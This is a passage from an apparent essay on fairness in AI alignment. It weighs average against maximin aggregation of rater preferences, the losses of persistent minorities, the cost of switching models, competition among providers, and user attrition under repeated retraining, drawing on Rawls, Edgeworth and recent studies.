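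Their experiments are more informative. In the first, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on preferences about film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive text and the other 20% wanted short text. RLHF with a single reward model produced positive but long text, while training with the maximin objective produced text that was both positive and short. This was an easy case, since the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment.

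The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu 2, and had GPT-4 simulate the raters, with different preferences for each group. As the minority shrank, the reward model got worse at predicting the minority's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

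At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than guessing, which would be right half the time. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the finished models on three pairs of groups at 10:1, with GPT-4 judging by each group's tastes. By the majority's tastes, the trained model beat the original Tulu 2 in 54–56% of comparisons. By the minority's tastes, it won only 45–46%, so the minority would have been better off without the training. Maximin training raised the minority's figure to 56–60% without lowering the majority's, which was 54–58%, though the test used only 50 prompts. The simulated raters were given fixed tastes, so the results show how pooling affects a persistent minority, but not whether real raters form one.

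### Whether real raters form fixed minorities

Two studies of Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in five countries, suggest different answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* estimates the preferences of 2,387 of these people and computes how each would fare under different objectives, compared with a model that picks answers at random. Under both the average objective and ordinary RLHF, some people do worse than under the random model, and their losses don't even out over the whole set of prompts. Requiring that everyone do at least as well as under the random model protects them but lowers average welfare somewhat. Most of that reduction comes from a small number of people whose preferences are hard to accommodate. The estimates rest on only about 57 comparisons per person, and noise in them makes people look more different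 than they are, so the true number of persistent losers may be smaller.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether personal differences help predict what people choose. They split each rater's preferences into a shared part and a personal part, then predicted choices in comparisons kept out of training. For 200 Community Alignment raters, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They also found no reliable benefit from including the personal part in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries.

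The method can detect strong disagreement. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. If real raters were split as neatly as the simulated ones in the 2024 experiments, the method would probably have detected it. Subtler patterns could still exist. The shared part predicts only about two-thirds of choices in Community Alignment, and even in artificial data with clear personal differences, the method matched only about half of users to their own preferences.

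Some of the choices that remain unexplained may not be losses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes pick an answer without having any underlying preference, and a rater who doesn't care loses nothing when the model gives the other answer. Baharav and colleagues also found little conflict in three real datasets, including ones on food donations and trolley problems. People's preferences were so similar that every rule they tested gave each group its share, and the rules diverged only when they selected subsets of people who disagreed more. These results suggest that much disagreement over taste is closer to Edgeworth's picture than to Rawls's, with a minority of exceptions.

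Some differences between groups do recur. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their own choosing. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. These are differences of degree, though, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both overall and among older people. Age is unusual because most young users will eventually be old. Gains and losses could therefore even out over a lifetime, as Edgeworth's argument requires, but only if tastes change with age rather than staying with a generation.

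### Worse answers for the same groups

The evidence of persistent losses is stronger for answer quality than for taste. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests by Chinese speakers, generated English versions at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of them to 34 models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for a feature of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, raised the quality of the answer by between 0.04 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The effect on one answer is small, but it appeared in every kind of writing task they tested, and a person's English does not vary at random between prompts. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that undesirable behaviour, including inaccurate answers and refusals, was more common for users with weaker English, less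 education or a home outside the United States; many people fit all three descriptions.

Gaps between languages can be much larger. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) measures how many of the expected keywords appear in answers to factual questions. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models covered 94% of them in English, 51% in Hindi and 27% in Hebrew. The larger model covered 97%, 77% and 69%. Hebrew speakers therefore lose regularly under either model, though by less under the larger one.

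*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces gaps like these partly to training data that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Hebrew speakers were not outvoted, since no majority of raters asked for inaccurate answers in Hebrew, and a developer can often improve those answers without making the English ones worse. Still, the aggregation objective can affect which problems a developer fixes first. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* reports 1.5 billion speakers of English and 9 million of Hebrew, so one extra point of satisfaction for every English speaker adds as much to the total as about 167 extra points for every Hebrew speaker. A developer with a limited budget who maximized the average could put Hebrew last in every round of training, whereas a floor would force the developer to attend to it.

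A developer also has to know about the losses. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. English accounted for 76% of the conversations but an estimated 26% of internet users, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Comparisons from such a source contain almost no evidence about how well a model serves speakers of those three languages.

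Averages can hide losses even when the data include everyone. The leading reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) score text higher when it contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but also when it confirms stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies cancel out in the overall bias score, which is close to zero. Edgeworth's argument requires gains and losses to balance within each person's life, but a woman who keeps getting stereotyped answers about her career gains nothing from the model's better treatment of religion.

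### Low stakes and high stakes

Tone and length have the lowest stakes. Older users might find a model too chatty on all 1,000 prompts, but this would only irritate them, and they can often avoid it by asking for a different style. The average objective is a reasonable standard here even if the same people always lose. Rawls's concession fits this case best, since the strains of commitment concern life prospects.

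Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the views of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics, and that prompting a reward model to take a group's perspective does not fully solve the problem. One unwelcome answer to a political or moral question, such as one about taxes or immigration, does little harm. But someone with unusual views on one topic may well have unusual views on others, so her losses could stay small on each prompt but never even out. Whether they add up to something serious depends on how much people rely on the model to understand public life.

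A single loss on a medical or legal answer can damage someone's health or make her lose her home. Edgeworth's argument fails here even if chance decides who loses, as it did in the example of the benefits claim. There is also some evidence that the losses are not random. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested model safety in ten languages, and human reviewers judged the supporting information that a model gave, such as legal alternatives to a harmful request, to be better in English than in Farsi. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that unequal service can lead to unequal wages and quality of life as employers build models into everyday work.

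Raters' comparisons are least informative on these questions. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues declared a tie 65% of the time when they judged trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Many of their conversations may not have involved safety, and people without medical or legal training can't easily tell which of two confident answers is wrong.

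Decisions about third parties fit Edgeworth's argument worst. The tenant in the landlord example sends no prompts of her own, so she can't recover on other prompts what she loses on this one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also analyses preferences about kidney transplants, where an aggregation objective can easily miss such people. Respondents chose between pairs of patients who differed in features such as years of waiting, obesity and expected years of life gained. They largely agreed about which way each feature should count, so the average objective leaves few of them very dissatisfied. But a patient whose features count against her will lose to almost anyone she is compared with, and the more the respondents agree, the more certain her loss becomes. The calculation counts the respondents' satisfaction but not her welfare. Switching to the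 maximin objective would not help her unless the developer also included patients among the groups whose satisfaction it counts.

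## Whether being able to switch models removes the strain

People can tolerate a bad arrangement more easily if they are free to leave it. A chatbot user who gets poor answers can quickly try another company's model, so her situation seems to lack the finality that the strains argument requires. Whether she can really leave depends on what alternatives she has and how difficult or expensive it would be to switch.

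### Why Rawls assumes that people cannot leave

Rawls works out his principles for a closed society, one with no dealings with other societies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he adds that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death. He knows no real country is like this. The simplification keeps attention on how institutions should treat people who will spend their whole lives under them.

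Rawls contrasts a society with voluntary associations such as churches and universities. Adults who join an association already have aims of their own, and they can compare membership with their life outside it. An association can also have its own goals and offer better terms to people who would advance them, as a university does when it recruits a famous scientist. Rawls thinks a society may not treat its citizens this way, because it has no comparable goals and nobody has a life outside it that would let them bargain over terms.

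Rawls argues that people do not accept a government's authority merely by staying in a country they are free to leave. Emigrating means leaving the culture that raised us and the language in which we think, and these ties form long before we could choose them. A church member who loses her faith can leave and keep all her rights as a citizen, so Rawls regards a church's authority over its members as voluntary. The right to emigrate is too hard to use to make a government's authority voluntary in the same way. David Hume made a similar point in 1748, comparing the citizen who stays to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

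### Product or basic structure

Leaving a chatbot seems easier than leaving a country. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) points out that users can choose between providers, switch, or run an open model on their own computers. On this view, a chatbot is a product that people can stop using if they dislike it.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel takes a different view of AI in general. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that a society's basic structure consists of people and technology working together, and that AI now shapes important parts of it. He gives two reasons for applying principles of justice to AI systems. First, they profoundly affect people's life chances, since they help determine who gets bail, welfare, public housing or a loan. Second, they affect what Rawls calls background justice. Many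 transactions that are each acceptable can add up to inequalities so large that poorer people have to take whatever the rich offer them. Some institutions have to counteract this drift, and AI systems increasingly do part of that work when they allocate credit, insurance and public services.

These two views are mostly about different uses of AI. Gabriel wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and his examples are mainly systems that officials and companies apply to other people. A defendant, for example, can't switch to a more favourable bail algorithm. The same language model could be a product when someone asks it for recipes and part of the basic structure when a benefits office uses it to assess her claim.

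Background justice does raise a problem for the product view, though, because unfairness can build up even when everyone is free to switch models. Suppose employers come to expect work done with AI, and the assistants that group B's members use serve them badly. B could fall steadily behind through a long series of free choices. The option to switch would prevent this only if B's members used it and ended up with assistants that served them well.

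### A formula for exit

The strains test from earlier compares what a group gets with $b$, the lowest satisfaction its members could live with. To allow for exit, let $m$ be the model that group $g$ uses now, $a$ the best alternative for that group, and $c_g$ the cost of switching, measured in points of satisfaction. The group's effective minimum is

$$E_g = \max\{V_g(m),\; V_g(a) - c_g\}.$$

The alternative could be another model, a search engine or a human adviser. Group B's satisfaction with model X is 1, and its members could accept 4.

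| Best alternative for B | Cost of switching | Satisfaction after switching | Effective minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a rival offers 7 and switching takes away 1 point, B's members can reach 6, and X causes them no serious strain. If switching takes away 4 points, they would still switch, but they would end up with 3, which is less than they can bear. If it takes away 7, they would stay with X. The last row describes rivals that train their models in the same way as X and also offer B a 1, so B's members would gain nothing by switching even if they lost no points by doing so.

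Rivals that all use the average objective can still release different models if they serve different people. If four-fifths of a rival's users belonged to B, the averages for X, Y and Z would be 2.8, 5.6 and 6, so the rival would release Z and B's members could get a 6 there. But if all the developers have similar users, or hire raters from the same platforms, they will tend to release something like X.

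Switching is also harder for some members of a group than for others. Suppose a rival offers 7, and half of B's members lose 1 point by switching while the other half lose 5. Their effective minimums are 6 and 2. Half the group is well below the average of 4, even though that average looks bearable. The strains test concerns the people who fare worst, so the relevant loss is that of the members who would find it hardest to leave.

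The developer of X also does not control the rival. Rawls's parties have to consider every foreseeable circumstance, including the rival raising its prices or going out of business. If B escapes serious strain only because another company offers a 7, the market passes the test for now, but the average objective has not passed it on its own.

### How readily people switch

Many enthusiasts already use several models. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which models they used, 82.4% had used two or more in the previous six months, and 52.9% three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user only has to open another browser tab.

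That conclusion probably holds for the people they reached, about 80% of whom used AI daily, but it may not hold for others. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and weighted the results to match the country's AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. People over 65 relied on an average of 1.4 assistants, compared with 1.6 for people aged 35 to 44, though only 72 respondents were over 65.

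The survey can't show whether the 57% who stick to one assistant are satisfied or stuck. Habit seems to matter. Among the ChatGPT users in the survey by Awan and colleagues, those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come from another model rated it 2.82. Part of the gap may arise because people who liked their first model stayed with it. But someone who has used only one model can't easily tell whether another would serve her better, and the option to switch doesn't help her if she doesn't know that a better model exists.

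Even experienced users sometimes find switching too much trouble. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten people in their twenties to keep a diary of their AI use for four days and then interviewed them. All ten regularly used at least two models, but four sometimes stayed with a familiar one because explaining their background to another would take more effort than any improvement was worth. One, a wildlife photographer, said Gemini knew how much he loved birds, and that he could spend a whole day getting Claude to the same point. With only ten participants, the study can't show how common this is, but it does show that having to explain their background again can keep people from switching.

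Switching may become harder as models remember more about their users. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a person who has told an AI about her relationships and ways of coping would lose something personal by leaving, and would also have to teach a new system her preferences. It suggests that a right to transfer this history between providers would make leaving easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more optimistic, since AI agents could do most of the work of moving between services. It argues that lasting lock-in would come mainly from history that users can't export and from other people who refuse to move. Both arguments are theoretical, and they agree that a user's stored history is the main thing that could keep her from switching.

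### When a company withdraws a model

Companies also make people switch by removing the model they prefer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected, some because they had become attached to its personality. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then restored access, but only for paying users, so the complaints did not help people who couldn't pay.

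*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users of AI companions who exported their chat logs or wrote summaries of a companion's personality to recreate it on another model. Other users saw the companion as inseparable from the platform, so for them even a perfect copy of the data would not make the alternative as good as the original. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* also warns that technical portability may not be enough.

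These users are unusually attached, and most people probably lose little when a company updates a model. But the cases show that a user who is satisfied now can lose the model she likes and be left with whatever alternatives she has. Group B's members might switch to a rival whose model gives them 7 and find a year later that the rival has replaced it with one that gives them 2.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer some protection against this, because a company can't withdraw copies that others already have. The best of them trail the best closed models by months, which is a small disadvantage for most purposes. But the strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so most people would have to rely on another company to run them. Benchmarks also measure general ability rather than how well a model serves B, so a model that trails overall could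 serve B much better than X does, or just as badly.

### How different the alternatives are

Switching helps only if another model would treat the user differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and, for each request, picked out the 50 most similar answers. These came from about eight models on average, whereas most would have come from one or two if every model had its own style.

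Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticise how the earlier study measured similarity. That study converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how close two lists were. Any two answers to the same request tend to score highly, and 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas passed the threshold the earlier study had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the earlier study passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained to be explained. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

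They pointed out that nobody had compared the models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison in several languages. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike. Repeated answers from a single model had a similarity of 0.857. A user who wants variety therefore gains something by switching models, but less than by asking another person.

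Shared mistakes are more serious than shared metaphors, such as every chatbot comparing time to a river. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, they had picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if different companies had built them. A user who moves to a better model will see fewer mistakes, but asking a second strong model is a weaker check than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the number of providers may overstate the real diversity.

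The evidence on values is more mixed. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39, while xAI's Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically different from zero. A conservative user who found the other seven unsympathetic could have switched only to Grok, and a strongly conservative user might not have liked Grok either. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reviews several studies that found similar convergence, but also others in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western models favoured liberal democracy. When *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave models hard choices between two values, models from the same company tended to favour the same values, but these differed between companies, so users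 who care about those choices do have alternatives.

Models may converge partly because of how developers collect comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, finds that people's preferences vary much more than the answers of many leading models. If a rater has to choose between two nearly identical answers and wants neither, developers can't learn from her choice what she does want. Developers who collect data this way will all miss the same preferences, and group B will get a 1 from whichever model it switches to.

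Similar answers are not always bad. If every model gave B a 7, nobody in B would need to switch. Alternatives can also differ a lot in quality. Hebrew speakers who moved from the smaller Llama model to the larger one, for example, would get much more complete answers. They would still be worse served than English speakers, but the strains test requires only that they could accept the result.

### Competition among providers with different biases

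Economists have long argued that competition makes companies serve their customers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) proves a version of this for AI companies whose aims differ from their users'. Its example is a doctor who can consult several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every sponsor wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. No single model is trustworthy, but a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so averaging the sponsors' aims cancels the biases and leaves only the patients' interests.

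The theorem requires something like this cancellation. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's benefit, between 0 and 1, from taking action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be the benefit to provider $i$. There must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative, and a constant $k$ such that for every action and every state of the facts

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + k - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is small when some mixture of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. In the version closest to switching, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user evaluates them all and picks the best one for her. If a perfectly aligned provider with the same information would give her $u^*$, then in any equilibrium, meaning any situation where no provider could do better by changing its policy alone, she gets at least

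$$u^* - 2\varepsilon.$$

If $u^*$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, she gets at least 0.8. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the guarantee falls to 0.1 and is nearly worthless.

The proof starts from the assumption that she gets less than this. Any provider could then attract her by answering as a perfectly aligned provider would. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing this, so the present outcome serves each provider's aims at least as well as that change would. The user's interests are approximately a mixture of those aims, so the present outcome must serve her nearly as well, which contradicts the assumption.

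For group B, the important condition is that the providers' biases differ. If one drug company sponsored every model, no set of weights would cancel its bias, and competition would not protect the doctor. Likewise, competition does not protect B if all the rivals neglect it in the same way. The theorem therefore makes the last row of the exit table precise.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixtures exist. They wrote 100 versions of a prompt that each made a language model judge ethical scenarios slightly differently, and looked for the weighted mixture closest to a target set of judgements. The mixture's squared error was about half that of the best single version, and about a quarter for film ratings. These versions were designed to differ, but in a test with real opinion polls and nine language models, adding models also generally brought the mixture closer to individual people's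 views.

The theorem also assumes that the user can work out in advance how much each model would benefit her, and that she uses the one she picks as well as possible. Few people could do this for medical or legal advice. It assumes she loses nothing by switching providers, so $c_g$ is zero. It also assumes that providers care only about what she ends up doing, whether or not she uses their product, which isn't true of a company that mainly wants subscription fees. Collina and colleagues call the analysis highly stylised.

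### What personalisation changes

The first theorem has only one user, so it can't describe a conflict between groups A and B. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users who want different things. The result depends on whether providers can treat those users differently.

If providers can tailor their answers to each user, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the relevant providers share. The theorem also requires that each provider's aims divide into separate parts, one for each user, and that some mixture of the different providers' parts for her comes close to her interests. A provider can then compete for one user without changing what it offers the rest, so the argument from the single-user case applies to each user.

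If every provider must offer the same policy to everybody, all the users can end up worse off. The proof uses two providers, both of which know a fact that two users need. Provider 1 would like the first user to know it, but cares twice as much about keeping the second user uninformed. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. A user who learns the fact gets a payoff of 1, and a user who doesn't gets 0.1 by playing safe.

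| | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both providers stay silent | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.1 |
| One provider tells everybody | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each provider tells only its favoured user | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

With a single public policy, neither provider gains by speaking, so both stay silent and both users get 0.1. With personalisation, each provider tells the user it wants to inform, and neither can stop the other. Both users learn the fact, and both providers end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Competition helps the users here because it lets the providers undermine each other.

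A single policy can still work under the stronger condition that each provider's aims are a mixture of the users' interests. Collina and colleagues prove that even then, one new user can remove the guarantee for everyone else if a provider wants to keep her uninformed. With personalisation, existing users keep their guarantee whoever joins.

Personalisation also weakens the conflict between aggregation objectives. If a developer could give A's members model X and B's members model Z, A's satisfaction would be 10 and B's would be 6. The average would be 9.2, higher than any single model achieves, and B would do as well as under maximin. Personalisation could probably settle much of the disagreement about tone, length and style, but it can't settle disputes about what a model should do to third parties, because giving the landlord the model he prefers doesn't help the tenant.

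Some groups would still depend on very few providers. Collina and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of different demographic groups. Combining more models improved the fit, but among political groups, very conservative respondents remained the hardest to match. The best mixtures for Mormon and Jewish respondents relied heavily on particular models. If a company behind one of those models closed or changed the model, these groups would lose more than others.

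Personalisation also makes switching harder. A provider has to learn about its users to tailor its answers, and users lose the benefit of that knowledge when they leave. Suppose the present provider knows B's members well and gives them a 3. A rival could give them a 7 after a year of getting to know them, but would start at 2, so many would stay. The theorem rules this out by assuming free switching, so its conclusion is most plausible where users can take their history with them.

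### When somebody else chooses the model

Some people have no choice of model. In Zou's survey, only 28% of paid Copilot plans were personal purchases, and employers or schools provided the rest. An employee may be free to use another chatbot at home, but that won't help with work she has to do on the company's system. To switch models there, she would have to find another job. If X gives her a 1 and a rival would give her a 7, she will stay if leaving would set her back more than 6 points, and giving up a salary could easily do that.

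Competition still affects which model the employer buys. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al.) mentions that an employer might evaluate the models and sign the contract. But the theorem's guarantee applies to whoever chooses the model. If the employer chooses, providers compete to serve the employer's interests, and the employee benefits only as far as her interests coincide with them. If a company's staff are 80% A and 20% B and it buys the model with the highest average productivity, it applies the average objective a second time and could end up with X even if a model that suited B was on sale.

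People who deal with a public agency usually have even less choice. Someone applying for disability benefits can't take her claim to a competing office whose model reads her medical records more accurately. She could give up the claim or move to another country, but Rawls's reply about emigration applies to her almost unchanged. Her effective minimum is whatever she gets under the agency's model. Gabriel's argument is also most convincing here, because the model helps determine what she receives from her own state.

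The tenant can switch to some extent, because she can apply for a different flat and landlords don't all use the same software. But if their models tend to make the same mistakes, a second application is less of a fresh chance than it appears. She may never find out which models assessed her, and landlords have no reason to choose a model for how well it treats applicants.

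## What happens to a model when dissatisfied users leave

A user who leaves a chatbot also stops providing evidence of what she wants. If the developer retrains the model on data from the remaining users, the next version may suit people like her even less, and more of them may leave. Her leaving can therefore hurt similar users who stay, even if it solves her own problem.

Machine-learning researchers call this process stable if groups keep their shares of the users through repeated rounds of leaving and retraining. This differs from Rawls's psychological stability, in which people come to support a principle they know they live under. A group can keep its share because its members have no alternative, or because every group is leaving at the same rate. Yet Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) present *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* as a direct instance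 of Rawls's theory of justice and stability. They cite his view that the difference principle lasts because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. The users in their analysis only stay or leave, depending on how well the model serves them, and do not consent to a principle or try to maintain one.

### One provider and two groups

The process has four steps, which repeat:

1. The developer releases a model, and each group $k$ suffers an average loss $R_k$. A higher loss means worse service.
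2. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of the group stays. The higher the loss, the smaller the fraction.
3. New users arrive, $b_k$ of them from group $k$, so the group's size changes from $\lambda_k$ to $\lambda_k \nu(R_k) + b_k$.
4. The developer retrains the model on data from the new mix of users, and each group counts in proportion to its share.

Suppose a model has a single setting, such as how cautious its answers are. Sixty per cent of users want it at +1 and the rest want it at −1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and the one she wants. A fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays, and nobody new arrives. The average objective puts the setting at users' average preference, $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the losses are $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for the +1 group and $1.2^2 = 1.44$ for the −1 group. About 53% of the +1 group stays but only 24% of the −1 group, so their shares become about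 77% and 23%. Retraining on the remaining users then moves the setting further towards +1.

| Round | Setting | Loss for +1 | Loss for −1 | Average loss | Shares afterwards | Original users left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 77% / 23% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 2.37 | 0.71 | 97% / 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.004 | 3.74 | 0.13 | 99.9% / 0.1% | 25% |

After three rounds, the −1 group has almost disappeared. Average loss among current users has fallen from 0.96 to 0.13 as the people the model served worst have left. A developer who watched only that figure would mistake the drop for an enormous improvement in the model.

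The maximin objective puts the setting at 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. Each group keeps about 37% of its members per round, so their shares of the remaining users stay at 60% and 40% however often the developer retrains. But after three rounds only 5% of the original users remain, compared with 25% under the average objective. A developer who cared only about the number of users would prefer the average objective here.

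A utilitarian could also object that the example doesn't follow her rule. Utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being, including that of people who have stopped using a product, whereas this developer drops them from the calculation. If the developer kept the original weights of 60% and 40%, the setting would stay at 0.2 in every round. The −1 group would still shrink faster, but the model would not get worse for its remaining members. The downward spiral is therefore an objection to averaging over current users, which is a narrower view than the one Rawls was criticizing.

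### When an even split breaks down

Newcomers can slow or stop the spiral. Suppose the two groups start equal in size, equal numbers of newcomers arrive from each, and chance then makes one group slightly larger. Retraining moves the model a little towards that group, so the other group's loss rises and more of its members leave, but the newcomers pull the shares back towards equality.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable if the groups' losses respond strongly enough to a small change in shares. The threshold depends on how many users leave each round anyway, since newcomers replace them, and on how sensitive users are to a rise in loss. In the example with +1 and −1, the response measures 4 and the threshold is about 3.4, so the split is unstable. A small gap between the groups' shares grows by about 10% a round at first. Without newcomers it would grow much faster,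 and shares of 51% and 49% would become 53% and 47% after a single round.

The shares can become more stable when users leave more readily. If the fraction who stayed were $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$, the threshold would rise to about 6.4 and the even split would hold. But 86% of each group would leave every round, and Rawls would hardly count the split's stability as support for the rule when it held only because equal numbers of new people kept replacing those who left.

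The spiral can start even when the groups are the same size. In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two equal groups and trained a simple classifier that served both well. A different classifier could serve either group slightly better, but would do no better than chance for the other. Random fluctuations eventually left one group with slightly less data, and retraining increased the difference. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. Retraining can therefore turn a group that falls behind by chance into a lasting minority. Because an early loss makes later losses more likely, the losses are not independent, as Edgeworth's argument requires them to be.

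A limit on each group's loss can prevent this without equalising the losses. Suppose a developer uses the average objective but limits each group's loss to 1.21, which keeps the setting between −0.1 and 0.1. With equal numbers of newcomers, a setting that starts on the +1 side settles at 0.1, and the shares settle at about 56% and 44%. The −1 group does somewhat worse than under maximin but does not disappear.

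Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if every group's loss stays below a certain limit, no group's share of users will fall below a chosen minimum. For example, suppose there are two groups, each supplies half the newcomers, and neither ever keeps more than half its members in a round. A group that starts with more than 30% of users will then stay above 30% as long as it keeps at least a sixth of its members each round. The general guarantee requires only that losses stay under the limit, so it supports a floor on satisfaction rather than the full maximin objective. It is hard to apply, though, because a developer would need to know how departures depend on loss.

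### Protecting groups the developer can't identify

Many developers don't know which group a user belongs to, so they can't calculate the worst-served group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation, which considers many ways of weighting the examples in the data and chooses the model with the lowest loss under the worst of these weightings. If the range of weightings is wide enough, one of them puts all the weight on a given group's data. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as that group's loss, so keeping it low also keeps the group's loss low, even if nobody knows who is in the group. The developer only has to assume a minimum group size, such as a fifth of users.

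In practice, the method comes down to choosing a threshold $\eta$ and minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{loss} - \eta)_+^2\big],$$

where the plus sign means that any loss below the threshold counts as zero. In the first round of the example, with a threshold of 1, the +1 group's loss of 0.64 would count for nothing. The −1 group's loss of 1.44 would still count, so training would lower the setting until it reached 0, where neither loss exceeds 1. This is the maximin answer, and the developer didn't need to know who was in which group.

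The method sometimes matches maximin less closely, because it may concentrate on a few people with very high losses in a group that is generally well served. It also can't distinguish a neglected minority from bad data or from people who deliberately submit misleading feedback. In the simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80% in both groups, and accuracy was 75% even for a group that made up only 1% of the data. But Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using it for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered past discrimination.

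The researchers also tested the method on text autocomplete with 1,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person retyped ten tweets, written in either African-American English or Standard American English, using one of ten autocomplete systems. Half the systems minimised average loss and half used the robust method. The participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly.

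This is encouraging because the minority gained a lot and the majority lost little. But nobody in the study left a service. The participants retyped tweets in a dialect the researchers had assigned to them, and saying they would use a system is weaker evidence than using it. Their comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so some of the gain may come from the type of words the robust method completed well.

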